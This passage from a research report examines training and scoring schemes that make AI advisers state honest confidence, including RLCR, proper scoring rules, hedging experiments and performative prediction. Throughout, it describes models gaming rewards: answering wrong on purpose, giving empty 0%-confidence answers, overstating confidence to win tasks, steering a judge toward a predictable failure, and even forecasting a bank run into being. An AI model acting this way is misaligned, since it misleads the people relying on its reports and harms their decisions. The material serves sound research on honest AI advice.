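An unsuccessful attempt on a larger model fits this explanation. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on trivia questions with a reward like RLCR's. In the longest run, of 437 steps, average confidence stayed between 91% and 93% while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The training had received little tuning, and the paper concludes only that calibration didn't emerge easily. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples with suitable confidence levels then reduced the calibration error to about 3 points on the same kind of question.

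Wang and colleagues use similar fine-tuning to prepare a model for RLCR. They collect 50 responses to each question and replace the confidence stated in each one with the average of two numbers: the fraction of the 50 that were right, and 1 if that response was right or 0 if it was wrong. If 60% were right, a right response gets 80% and a wrong one gets 30%. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples at each confidence level, so it practices stating low confidence before RLCR begins scoring it. It learns to imitate the reasoning in the right responses only.

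With this preparation, the calibration error after RLCR fell from 14.5 points to 8.6 on mathematics and from 31.2 to 18.2 on other subjects. Accuracy rose slightly on both.

### Calibration on unfamiliar subjects

A judge often needs an adviser most on questions unlike those the adviser was trained on. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) adds four more experiments to the evidence on such questions. The table compares average Brier scores on subjects outside the training data, where always saying 50% would score 0.25.

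| Experiment | Model | Training questions | Brier score after correctness-only training | Brier score after RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Damani and colleagues | OLMo-2-7B | HotpotQA | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 0.49 | 0.28 |
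| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B | Mathematics | 0.53 | 0.30 |

RLCR improved the score in every case, usually by a lot. Yet every model trained on mathematics still scored worse on other subjects than if it had always said 50%. Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA training produced the best results, perhaps because they deliberately withheld evidence from the model. This comparison is rough because the test questions differed between experiments. Wang and colleagues' preparatory fine-tuning improved their score from 0.31 to 0.23, slightly better than always saying 50%.

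### Methods that add to RLCR

Lee and Lee's own method, RL-ARC, has the model also state r, its confidence that its reasoning was sound. The method adds a second penalty to the Brier penalty, proportional to (q − r)² if the answer is right and to r² if the answer is wrong. This is meant to discourage high confidence in answers that rest on doubtful reasoning.

Models trained with RL-ARC were better calibrated than those trained with RLCR in every comparison, and they lost less accuracy. The difference was largest for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Its accuracy on mathematics was 59.5% with the ordinary reward, 52.1% with RLCR and 56.7% with RL-ARC.

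But the extra penalties also make it profitable to understate. If both have a weight of w and the model chooses both numbers to maximize its reward, it does best by stating

$$q=\frac{p}{1+w\,p(1-p)}.$$

With w at 0.5, a model with a 70% chance of being right should say 63%. Some of RL-ARC's improvement may therefore come from a downward push that happens to offset overconfidence. The same push would make a well-calibrated model too cautious.

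Another extension deals with confidence in contradictory answers. Damani and colleagues sampled several responses to the same question and found that, on unfamiliar subjects, the model's confidence in contradictory answers often added up to more than 100%. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) instead trains Qwen3-8B to list several answers in one response, with a probability for each. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the probabilities. When only one answer can be right, a formatting reward encourages the model to keep the sum of the probabilities at or below 100%.

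On a medical dataset, the model listed three possible diagnoses for each patient. Each list contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 for three separate responses from a model trained with ordinary RLCR. But the first diagnosis was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for ordinary RLCR. A judge would therefore see more of the plausible alternatives but get a worse first suggestion. On HotpotQA questions with missing evidence, the list was slightly better in both respects.

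*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) measures a model's confidence by how often its responses agree, rather than by a stated number, because a model may give different confidence levels in responses that contain the same answer. The training rewards agreement among right responses and disagreement among wrong ones. With this method, a judge would have to sample many responses to find out how confident the adviser was.

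The largest model in any of these training experiments had 14 billion parameters, and its confidence didn't change. Apparently no one has published a test of RLCR on a frontier model. Larger models may be easier to calibrate because they predict their own performance more accurately, but they may also be better at finding ways to earn reward by failing deliberately.

### Advisers that gain from being believed

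All these models answered questions with known answers, and none was rewarded for persuading anyone. The experiments show that a model can learn to state more accurate probabilities when nothing else depends on them. They can't show whether the model had previously exaggerated its confidence or misjudged its chances of being right.

In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) separate the two by telling a language model its true chance of success on each task. The model reports high or low confidence, and a simulated user decides whether to give it the task. The model earns a fee whenever it gets the task, even if it fails. No one scores its reports, but it can lose the user's trust in the next round if it fails.

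The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks that, by its own estimate, it would probably fail. It rarely understated its confidence, reporting high confidence on 98% of the tasks where its chances were good. In 95% of the cases where its own estimates favoured one report, it chose that report, so it could identify which report was in its interest.

Arghal and colleagues then used real multiple-choice mathematics questions, on which the model had to judge its own chances of being right and could state any probability. When they asked for its confidence directly, the model stated 82% on average and was right 73% of the time, a gap of about 10 points. In the game, the gap was about 19 points. The model's stated confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well in the game, where it averaged only 13.9 points higher for right answers, compared with 28.5 points higher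 outside the game. Answers given with at least 90% confidence were right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% of the time in it.

A user who knows the model exaggerates can't undo most of this damage. Arghal and colleagues calculate that, in the version with known chances, 71% of the loss to a trusting user comes from information that the reports no longer contain.

The researchers described the fee to the model in a prompt and didn't train it to earn more. Such training could increase the exaggeration, and adding a proper score could reduce it. No published experiment appears to have trained a debater or consultant with both a reward for persuading the judge and a proper score for its own stated probability. Prasad and Nguyen didn't reward debaters for the probabilities they stated, and Kenton and colleagues rewarded their solver for convincing the judge but didn't score its confidence.

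Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment could supply most of what such a test needs, since it already has a judge and known answers. The solver would also state a probability, and its reward would include a score for that probability. Varying the score's weight in the reward would show how large that weight must be before an adviser's stated confidence becomes usable.

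## Whether scoring makes advisers hedge

Sceptics expect an adviser trained on a score to look for the easiest way to protect that score. The adviser could state its honest confidence, but it could also report a probability closer to 50% than it believes, influence the event or how someone settles the claim, or avoid making claims that can be scored. If the sceptics are right, a score that stops overstatement may leave the judge no better informed.

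Models take shortcuts when the reward allows it. For example, a model trained only on the Brier score learned to give worthless answers with 0% confidence. It is harder to gain reward by hedging, the first shortcut that sceptics predict.

### How a proper score treats hedging

An adviser hedges when it reports a probability closer to 50% than the one it believes. Saying 50% when its evidence supports 50% is honest. A strictly proper scoring rule penalizes both hedging and overstatement. Saying 70% when the evidence supports 90% adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the adviser's expected Brier penalty, raising it from 0.09 to 0.13. Saying 90% when the evidence supports 70% also adds 0.04.

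Hedging reduces the penalty for mistakes. If an adviser says 70% instead of 90%, the penalty falls from 0.81 to 0.49 in the one case in ten where the claim is false, but rises from 0.01 to 0.09 in each of the other nine. A developer who reviews only an adviser's failures will therefore prefer one that hedges.

Some strictly proper rules penalize overstatement more than hedging. If the evidence supports 80%, the log score penalizes saying 90% by an average of 0.064 bits more than saying 80%, and saying 70% by 0.037 bits more. An adviser that always states its exact belief avoids both extra penalties, but one whose reports are slightly erratic does best by aiming a little closer to 50%.

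Tan and colleagues trained three small models with a range of rewards, from one for correctness alone to one that penalized stating 90% confidence about twice as much as stating 70% when the true chance of being correct was 80%. The more heavily a reward penalized overstatement relative to understatement, the lower the models' confidence generally was compared with their accuracy. On one mathematics set, even the reward that penalized overstatement most heavily produced a well-calibrated model. But on a harder set, it cut accuracy on the easiest problems from 53% to 33%, which the theory doesn't predict.

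Developers can also encourage hedging by scoring calibration alone. Suppose an adviser makes two independent claims, one with a 90% chance of being true and one with a 10% chance. If it reports those probabilities, each claim falls in its own confidence band, and the average gap between confidence and outcome is 0.18. If it reports 50% for both, the claims share a band, and the gap is zero whenever exactly one of them is true, which happens 82% of the time. Reporting 50% therefore lowers the expected calibration error from 0.18 to 0.09, but raises the expected Brier penalty per claim from 0.09 to 0.25.

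Advisers have less reason to misstate their confidence as their record grows, because chance gaps between stated confidence and actual accuracy average out. Still, *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) warns that measures of this kind give forecasters a reason to bias their predictions deliberately, and *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) notes that no previously known measure was entirely free of this problem.

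### What brings hedging back

A risk-averse adviser cares about how much its score varies as well as the average, so the Brier score is not proper for it. Suppose the adviser receives $1 minus its Brier penalty and values money by its square root, so that each extra cent matters less than the one before. If its evidence supports 90%, it does best by saying about 83%.

Limits on penalties can make an adviser understate or overstate its confidence. If a developer withdraws any adviser that incurs a single Brier penalty above 0.5, no adviser can safely state more than 71%, whatever it believes. If the developer instead caps each penalty at 0.5, an adviser with evidence for 90% does best by claiming certainty, because the penalty for a false claim is 0.5 whether it stated 90% or 100%. A cap on the stated confidence, which the log score often needs, makes a nearly certain adviser understate.

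When scoring incentives are weak, other motives can shift the stated probability. A bonus for persuasion raises it, while a penalty for sounding confident, perhaps because raters dislike it, lowers it. A stake in the event can also distort the forecast. For example, a forecaster who loses money when it rains may overstate the chance of rain so that a good score offsets the loss. Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, studied such stakes, larger payments, and opportunities to hedge through a separate action, and found "complex distortions of reported beliefs".

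Forecasters may also fail to understand the rule. In *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon found that reporting a belief took people significantly more mental effort under two payment methods designed to reward honesty than when they were simply asked what they believed.

### People who knew how the score paid

Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui proposed a way to handle risk aversion in *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013). The score determines a forecaster's chance of winning a fixed prize instead of the size of a payment. Because the forecaster can only win or not win, one who wants the best chance of winning should report honestly, however much they dislike risk.

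Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people do. They recruited undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh, about 60 for each version of the experiment. In each of ten rounds, they told participants the chance that a computer would pick a red urn rather than a blue one (20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%), then asked them to report that chance. They could therefore recognize a false report without guessing what participants believed.

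A participant who reported q had a 1 − (1 − q)² chance of winning $8 if the urn was red, and a 1 − q² chance if it was blue. Each chance is 1 minus the Brier penalty. The table shows a participant's chances of winning when the true chance of red was 80%.

| Reported chance of red | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
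| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Danz and colleagues told every group that reporting their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. One group learned nothing more about the payments. Another received a short description of the procedure without figures. A third could see, for any report they considered, the chance of winning under each possible outcome. A fourth also had a calculator that worked out the overall chance.

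| What participants knew about the payments | False reports, all rounds | False reports when the true chance wasn't 50% | Reports that moved towards 50% when the true chance wasn't 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty gives the best chance | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |
| The same, with a description | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
| The same, with exact chances in each case | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| Exact chances and a calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% |

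Showing people the incentives nearly doubled the rate of false reports, and most of the increase came from reports that moved towards 50%. Another group learned its chances of winning only after each round, and its rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

People who saw no figures usually reported the chance they had been given, so confusion about the task can't explain the difference. Part of the problem was difficulty with arithmetic, which the calculator reduced. Some participants also seem to have wanted a decent chance of winning in either case. With a true chance of 80%, reporting 70% raises the chance of winning in the blue case from 36% to 51% and lowers the overall chance by only one percentage point. One participant explained in a survey that reporting 50% gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn came up.

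Danz and colleagues isolated the incentives by offering 162 people the same pairs of lotteries without asking for any belief. Most failed to pick the pair with the best overall chance of winning. When the chance of red was 20%, 50.6% chose a pair corresponding to a report nearer the middle, and 19.8% chose one nearer the extreme. Participants' attitudes to risk didn't predict their false reports. Paying money according to the quadratic score, without the lottery, produced a similar pattern, with 39.2% false reports when people saw the figures and 25.6% when they didn't.

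In *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa reanalysed the original data and confirmed the bias towards the centre. This supports the original calculations but adds no new participants. Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues (2020) also found that reports moved towards the middle in their own experiment, where they could rule out faulty incentives and hedging. They suspect that people habitually avoid the ends of a scale. Such a habit may account for some false reports in Pittsburgh, but it doesn't explain why false reports became more common when people saw the payments.

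Hedging of this kind can hide real differences from a judge. In another experiment, Danz and colleagues asked people for their chances of winning an arithmetic contest. When people weren't shown figures for the payments, men put their chances 15 points higher than women who had performed equally well. When they were shown the figures, the gap was 4 points and not statistically significant. The researchers could imitate the answers given with figures by artificially hedging those given without, but they couldn't reverse the process.

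### What may carry over to models

The participants read about the payments and thought them over for ten rounds, two of which counted. A model in reinforcement learning doesn't need to know the formula or combine two lotteries, because it gives thousands of answers and training favours whichever reports earn more on average. Ordinary training also gives it no reason to prefer a tolerable reward in both cases over a higher average. Damani and colleagues, among others, trained models on a mixture of correctness and Brier score. These models remained too confident on unfamiliar subjects, which is the opposite of hedging.

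A developer who only describes a scoring rule in a prompt has less reason to expect that the model won't hedge. The model then has to work out what the rule rewards, as the students did, and it may imitate the way people respond to such rules. The penalty for misreporting is small in training too, so a model that is ten points off receives only a weak signal to correct itself. Hedging can also be the better strategy under other payoffs, as when the estimator in prover-estimator debate protects itself by doubting every subclaim a little.

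Danz and colleagues suggest asking coarser questions with stronger incentives. Suppose a judge will act only if a claim is at least 80% likely. The adviser says whether its probability is above 80%. If it says yes, it gains 0.2 when the claim is true and loses 0.8 when it is false. If it says no, it gets nothing. An adviser that thinks the claim is 90% likely lowers its expected score by 0.1 if it says no. Under the Brier score, reporting 79% instead of 90% would lower its expected score by only 0.012. However, the judge gets less information, because a yes doesn't distinguish 81% from 99%.

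### When the number and the prose disagree

Most advice comes as prose, and a score for the stated number doesn't cover the words around it. An adviser can state 60% confidence and then argue as if the answer were certain. A judge who responds to the tone will end up too confident, while the adviser keeps its good score.

An adviser can also lower its penalty by being vague. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) gives the example "I believe the answer is apple", which a reader could reasonably take to mean 30% or 70%. If the adviser can choose the reading once the answer has been checked, it will claim to have meant 70% when it was right and 30% when it was wrong. Its Brier penalty is then 0.09 either way, the same as the average penalty for an honest adviser whose evidence supports 90% confidence.

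The confidence models express in words often differs from the confidence they give as a number. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, 300 puzzles without a definite answer. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, and the model knows only that it isn't in the white one. The model expressed unwarranted certainty in 14% of cases when asked in words whether the pencil was in the blue box, but gave the maximum rating in 80% when asked for its confidence on a scale from 1 to 5.

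The numerical question was somewhat ambiguous, since a model could be certain that the puzzle has no definite answer. But words and numbers also responded differently when Mazzaccara and colleagues strengthened 20 internal features associated with expressing uncertainty. This corrected 32 of the 34 overconfident answers in words but only one of the 241 overconfident scores. The results show that the two forms of confidence can differ, but they come from one small model answering without step-by-step reasoning, so they do not show how often this happens in larger models.

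When models aren't asked how confident they are, their wording is a weak guide to their accuracy. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), answers with a hedge were wrong 64.0% of the time and answers without one 40.2%. But 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge, so the absence of one is little reassurance. Models also rarely acknowledged when a question left out information needed to answer it. Only 27 of 471 attempted answers to such questions mentioned the missing information or the assumption made in its place.

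*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) found that most models rank phrases like "probably" and "possibly" in a fairly stable order, but the internal confidence behind each phrase changes from task to task. A judge can therefore infer that a model is less sure when it says "possibly" than when it says "probably", but can't reliably attach a percentage to either.

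One solution is to choose wording that matches the stated confidence number. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) assigns hedging phrases to levels of confidence, using a meta-analysis of how people interpret 35 common expressions, and trains models to use the phrase that matches their own uncertainty. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) has a model rewrite a finished answer with phrases suited to a target confidence. It gives each phrase a range of perceived confidence to allow for differences in how readers interpret it. In a protocol that scores the number, a separate rewriting step would also prevent the adviser from choosing the tone.

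### Scoring what readers conclude

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, instead scored the forecasts readers make from a text. They call a model linguistically calibrated if its text leads readers to calibrated forecasts. The model writes a paragraph, and a reader uses it to assign probabilities to possible answers to a related question. The model's score is the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the true answer.

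A debater is rewarded for persuasion, but the adviser gains only if the reader gives a high probability to whatever turns out to be true. Emphatic prose on weak evidence lowers the adviser's score when it misleads the reader, and vague prose lowers it too. If the evidence supports 90% but the text leaves the reader at 50%, the adviser scores −1 bit. Leaving the reader at 90% would have scored −0.47 bits on average.

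Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, in two stages. They first sampled many paragraphs on the same topic, had another model summarize them with the confidence in each claim based on how often it appeared, and trained Llama to imitate the summaries. They then used reinforcement learning to reward Llama based on the forecasts of an artificial reader. This reader consisted of one model that extracted possible answers from Llama's paragraph and another that assigned them probabilities.

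Human readers made better-calibrated forecasts from the resulting text than from text written by a model trained only for factual accuracy, and they were right at least as often. Simulated readers showed the same advantage on science questions unlike those used in training. Readers were told to ignore what they already knew, so the test measured what the text conveyed, not how people would combine it with their own opinions.

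When the models wrote biographies, another form of hedging appeared. The model from the first stage made more accurate claims than the one trained for factual accuracy, which Band and colleagues attribute to its larger share of less precise claims. For example, "He has worked in motor racing" is safer than naming the team and the year. Counting correct claims rewards this caution, but scoring a reader's answers to specific questions penalizes it, because a paragraph that never mentions the team doesn't help the reader identify it.

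Many of the trained model's confidence statements were percentages, so the experiment is weaker evidence about phrases such as "fairly sure". The method also fits the text to a particular reader. Suppose a reader distrusts AI and moves only halfway from 50% towards any stated probability. To leave that reader at 70%, the adviser has to say 90%. The reader's forecast is then accurate because the adviser exaggerated, and a more trusting reader of the same text would be misled. Scoring the adviser's own reported probability as well would reveal the exaggeration, because the adviser would score best by reporting 70% even while its prose implied 90%.

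## When the adviser can influence what happens or how it is settled

A rule that penalizes both overstatement and hedging can still fail if the adviser can influence the outcome. The proof that honesty is best assumes that nothing the adviser says can change p, the probability the evidence supports. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes this without saying so. It quotes a rare exception, McCarthy (1956), who wrote that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event".

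If an adviser can change an event's probability, p, it can improve its expected score by making the event more predictable. The unavoidable part of the Brier penalty, p(1 − p), is 0.25 for an event with a 50% chance, 0.09 at either 10% or 90%, and zero for a certainty. The unavoidable part of the log score's penalty also shrinks to zero as the event becomes certain to happen or not to happen.

Advisers can't influence the facts behind some claims. A debater arguing about a melting ice cube can't change the water level, although the argument may change what the judge decides about it. But people often ask for advice because they are about to act on it, and their actions help determine whether the adviser's forecast comes true.

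### Steering the judge towards a predictable failure

Suppose a judge asks for the chance that each of two options will succeed and takes the option with the higher forecast. Option A has a 60% chance and option B has 10%. If the adviser reports both chances truthfully, the judge takes A and the adviser's expected Brier penalty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the adviser instead says that A has a 5% chance, the judge takes B and the expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

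No one tries A, so no one finds out that the 5% estimate was wrong. The judge's chance of success has fallen from 60% to 10%, but the adviser still looks well calibrated because options it rates at 10% succeed one time in ten.

If the options have chances a and b of success, the adviser lowers its expected penalty by (a − b)(1 − a − b) when it steers the judge from the better one to the worse one. This is a reduction whenever the two chances add up to less than 100%, as they often do when the judge is choosing between ambitious projects. The adviser gets this reduction by understating the better option's chance. Calling B 65% would also get the judge to choose it, but the expected penalty would be 0.39.

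Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that this problem extends beyond the Brier score. As Hudson explains in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), they proved that no symmetric scoring rule can make honesty the best policy for a single adviser if the judge always takes the option with the most attractive forecast. A rule is symmetric if swapping the labels "success" and "failure" doesn't change the scores. In their example, which uses the log score, one option has a 50% chance of success and the other 25%. Honesty earns −1 bit on average. An adviser who says 20% for the better option gets the judge to take the other, and averages −0.81 bits.

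### Giving the adviser a stake in success

One solution is an asymmetric reward that favours the outcome the judge wants. Othman and Sandholm worked out a special case. The simplest version adds 1 to the adviser's reward if the chosen option succeeds. An honest forecast then has an expected reward of p², which is 0.36 for option A and 0.01 for option B, so the adviser is better off if the judge chooses A.

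Damani and colleagues used the same formula to train models, but with the correctness of the answer in place of the judge's success. In their setting, it removed the gain from answering wrong on purpose, which is also a way of choosing a predictable failure.

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the idea to any number of outcomes. They show that, apart from some degenerate cases, every rule that rewards honest recommendations amounts to giving or selling the adviser shares in the judge's project. For example, the judge could sell shares at every price from $0 to $1, each paying $1 if the project succeeds. An adviser who thinks success is 60% likely buys all the shares priced below 60 cents, which reveals its forecast. A quantity q of shares costs q²/2 in total and pays q if the project succeeds. Doubling the net payoff gives the formula of Damani and colleagues.

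The judge has to put a value on every outcome in advance and gets only limited information. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such a rule can give the adviser a positive incentive to report which option is best and its expected value, but nothing else about the possible results. For example, an adviser who was also rewarded for accuracy about the risk of a particular accident would favour options whose accident risk was easy to predict.

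Hudson adds that fully stating one's values is notoriously difficult, and that the method can fail if the outcome changes what the judge values or whether the judge can report honestly. An adviser with a stake in reported success would benefit from an easily satisfied judge.

### Sometimes taking the worse option

A judge who doesn't want to put values on outcomes can make every forecast testable. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, consider a company choosing between solar and wind energy. It pays experts for improving on the current forecast, which gives solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind two-fifths. The last expert agrees about wind but believes solar has only a one-third chance. If the expert reports both beliefs honestly, the company builds wind farms and the expert earns nothing, because the improved solar forecast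 is never tested. If the expert also falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company builds solar and rewards the expert for correcting the solar forecast.

To remedy this, Chen and colleagues propose that the company choose at random, giving every option some chance, and divide the score by the chance it gave the chosen option. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If any question might be marked, and rarely marked questions count for proportionately more, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

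In the earlier example, the judge might take the option with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other option 5% of the time. When the judge takes the option with the lower forecast, the penalty for that forecast is multiplied by 20. The adviser's average penalty is then the sum of the Brier penalties for both forecasts, whichever option it steers the judge towards, and lying about A raises that sum from 0.33 to 0.63.

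This honesty requires the judge to sometimes take an option that looks worse, which lowers the chance of success from 60% to 57.5%. Taking B only 1% of the time would reduce the loss, but a single surprising success for B would then give the adviser a penalty of 81. Chen and colleagues prove that a judge who uses a market of experts can't avoid this kind of randomization, and that a judge with one expert almost never can. If one of the options is disastrous, few judges could keep a commitment to sometimes take it, and Hudson points out that making the chance of taking an option very small would require enormous amounts of training data.

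### Scoring two advisers against each other

Hudson's solution lets the judge take the best option every time, without putting values on outcomes, but it needs at least two advisers. Each adviser receives its own score minus the others' average score, a formula that Kilgour and Gerchak proposed for competing forecasters. The judge's choice determines which forecasts are scored for all the advisers, so if one adviser steers the judge towards a more predictable option, the others' scores rise equally and the gain cancels out.

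Suppose both advisers know the true chances, and the judge relies on the most favourable forecast for each option. If both give A a 5% chance, they tie. But one of them could say 60% instead, which would lead the judge to take A, and that adviser would beat the other by 0.30. If both exaggerate B's chance as 70%, the judge takes B, and either adviser could switch to an honest 10% and win by 0.36.

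The table compares the adviser's expected reward under each arrangement. The last row assumes that the rival is honest.

| What the adviser receives | Honest about both options | Calls A 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Minus the Brier penalty on the chosen option | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| The same, plus 1 if the option succeeds | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Minus the Brier penalty, divided by the option's chance of being taken | −0.33 | −0.63 |
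| The rival's Brier penalty minus its own | 0 | −0.30 |

Hudson proves that, in every equilibrium, the judge takes the best option and all the advisers are honest about it. The advisers have no reason either to be honest or to lie about the options the judge rejects. Hudson also proves that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule can achieve this, so a developer is unlikely to create the incentive by accident.

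The judge can handle a large number of options by repeatedly halving the list and asking about the two halves, which takes ten comparisons for 1,024 options. A more elaborate version needs only one comparison.

The proofs assume that all the advisers have the same information. Suppose that both advisers know A's chance is 60%, but one wrongly thinks B's is 55% while the other knows it is 10%. If the judge averages the forecasts, the better-informed adviser can call A 0%, which brings the averages to 30% for A and 32.5% for B. The judge then takes B, and the better-informed adviser wins by 0.20, when the two would have tied if both had been honest. This lie would fail if the judge used the highest forecast for each option, but that judge would take B even with honest advisers if the mistaken one put B above 60%.

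Hudson hopes that two advisers drawn from the same model will have similar enough information, and gives a proof that doesn't need this assumption as a goal for future work.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecast can also affect an outcome when the judge has no options to compare. Suppose a charity publishes its adviser's forecast that an appeal will reach its target, and donors give more readily when success looks likely. If the adviser states q, the true chance becomes 0.4 + 0.4q. The only accurate statement is two-thirds, because 0.4 + 0.4 × 2/3 = 2/3. The expected Brier penalty is

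$$(q-0.4-0.4q)^2+(0.4+0.4q)(0.6-0.4q)=0.2q^2-0.4q+0.4,$$

which keeps falling until q reaches 1.

| Stated chance | Resulting chance | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.250 |
| 66.7% | 66.7% | 0.222 |
| 80% | 72% | 0.208 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.200 |

An adviser that claims certainty incurs a penalty of 0.04 for overstating the chance by 20 percentage points, but its claim also makes the event more predictable, which reduces its penalty by more than 0.04. The score therefore rewards overstatement even without a persuasion bonus or a rival. The log score, which gives an infinite penalty for false certainty, only reduces the problem. Under that rule, the adviser does best by stating about 82% when the resulting chance is about 73%.

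Machine-learning researchers call this performative prediction. The 2026 survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* gives the example of bank customers who change their finances to suit the model that predicts their credit risk.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that the charity's problem is typical. If the chance responds smoothly to the forecast, and the response isn't specially arranged, the best-scoring forecast short of certainty is almost never accurate. For two outcomes and the Brier score, the largest possible error is half the strength of the influence. Each extra percentage point in the charity's forecast adds 0.4 points to the true chance, so the error can reach 20 percentage points, as it does here.

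They also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes. They measured the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities as the square root of the summed squared errors. This distance averaged 0.10 and exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of cases.

Oesterheld and colleagues' example of a bank run shows how harmful this could be. A newspaper's AI publishes the chance that a bank's customers will rush to withdraw their money. Given how they assume readers respond, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate. If the AI said 10%, the bank would probably survive, and the expected Brier penalty would be 0.09. Announcing that a run is certain would make one about 95% likely, but the expected penalty would be only 0.054, so the AI would score better by causing the run.

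### Can a better formula fix it?

For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as the designer likes. These rules penalize a misstatement far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. To keep the charity's adviser within one percentage point of the truth, such a rule would have to penalize a small error near 67% almost 800 times as heavily as the same error near 50%. A model trained on it might learn very little about claims with probabilities near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that achieves this accuracy for two outcomes has similarly uneven penalties, and that with three or more outcomes no rule can guarantee forecasts as close to the truth as the designer likes.

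Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that strictly proper scoring rules do not deter manipulation. Chan adds audits to the model and constructs a simple class of rules that does deter it.

Changing the training procedure is more promising. Suppose the charity's adviser says 50% and appeals succeed 60% of the time. If training moves the adviser to 60%, appeals succeed 64% of the time, and after further rounds both numbers settle at two-thirds. The adviser becomes accurate because each update treats the observed success rate as fixed, even though the adviser's forecast affects it. Oesterheld and colleagues prove similar results for several learning methods, and for prediction markets in which each trader is too small to move the forecast much.

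However, accuracy alone doesn't protect the bank. The same procedure would settle at 10% if the AI's first forecast was below 60%, and at 90% if it was above 60%. It would not favour the outcome in which the bank survives.

The judge could instead ask what will happen under each possible response to the forecast. Each of these conditional forecasts takes a response as given, so it can't influence that response. But the judge then has to choose a response, and the adviser may steer that choice unless one of the earlier remedies applies. Hudson also warns against describing the options too broadly. If a professor asks only which restaurant to visit, the choice of meal is still open, and a forecast that the professor won't enjoy lunch may lead them to order a cheaper meal.

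### Scoring answers that no one reads

An unread forecast can't influence anyone. Armstrong and O'Rorke use this fact in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) to design a way of rewarding an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. On random occasions, the system hides the answer from everyone until the outcome is known, then scores it. On all other occasions, people read the answer and the oracle gets no reward. The oracle therefore does best by forecasting what would happen if no one read its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) confirms this with a diagram of causes and effects. What happens after people read an answer doesn't affect the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to make a self-fulfilling prophecy.

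This design suits warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future risks wants to use the predictions to stop them from coming true. A counterfactual oracle can report that a fault has an 80% chance of causing a blackout if nobody fixes it. If engineers read the report and fix the fault, the repair doesn't lower the oracle's score.

The design is less suitable when the judge wants to know what will happen after someone reads the answer. Suppose the charity's appeal has a 40% chance of success if no one sees a forecast. A counterfactual oracle would correctly forecast 40%, but publishing that forecast would raise the chance to 56%. The oracle also can't predict the results of a plan that people would adopt only after reading its advice.

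Someone must also be willing to go without the answer often enough to generate scores. If the system hides one answer in a hundred, 99% of the oracle's answers are not scored. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids this by hiding answers only in the world model that the AI uses for planning, so the result depends on that model.

Armstrong and O'Rorke also require the tasks to be episodic, meaning that the oracle maximizes only its reward for the current question. Otherwise, it could use an answer that people read to make a later, unread one easier to get right. Their other design limits the oracle to a list of permitted answers, so it can't compose a message to manipulate the reader.

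### Acting to bring the outcome about

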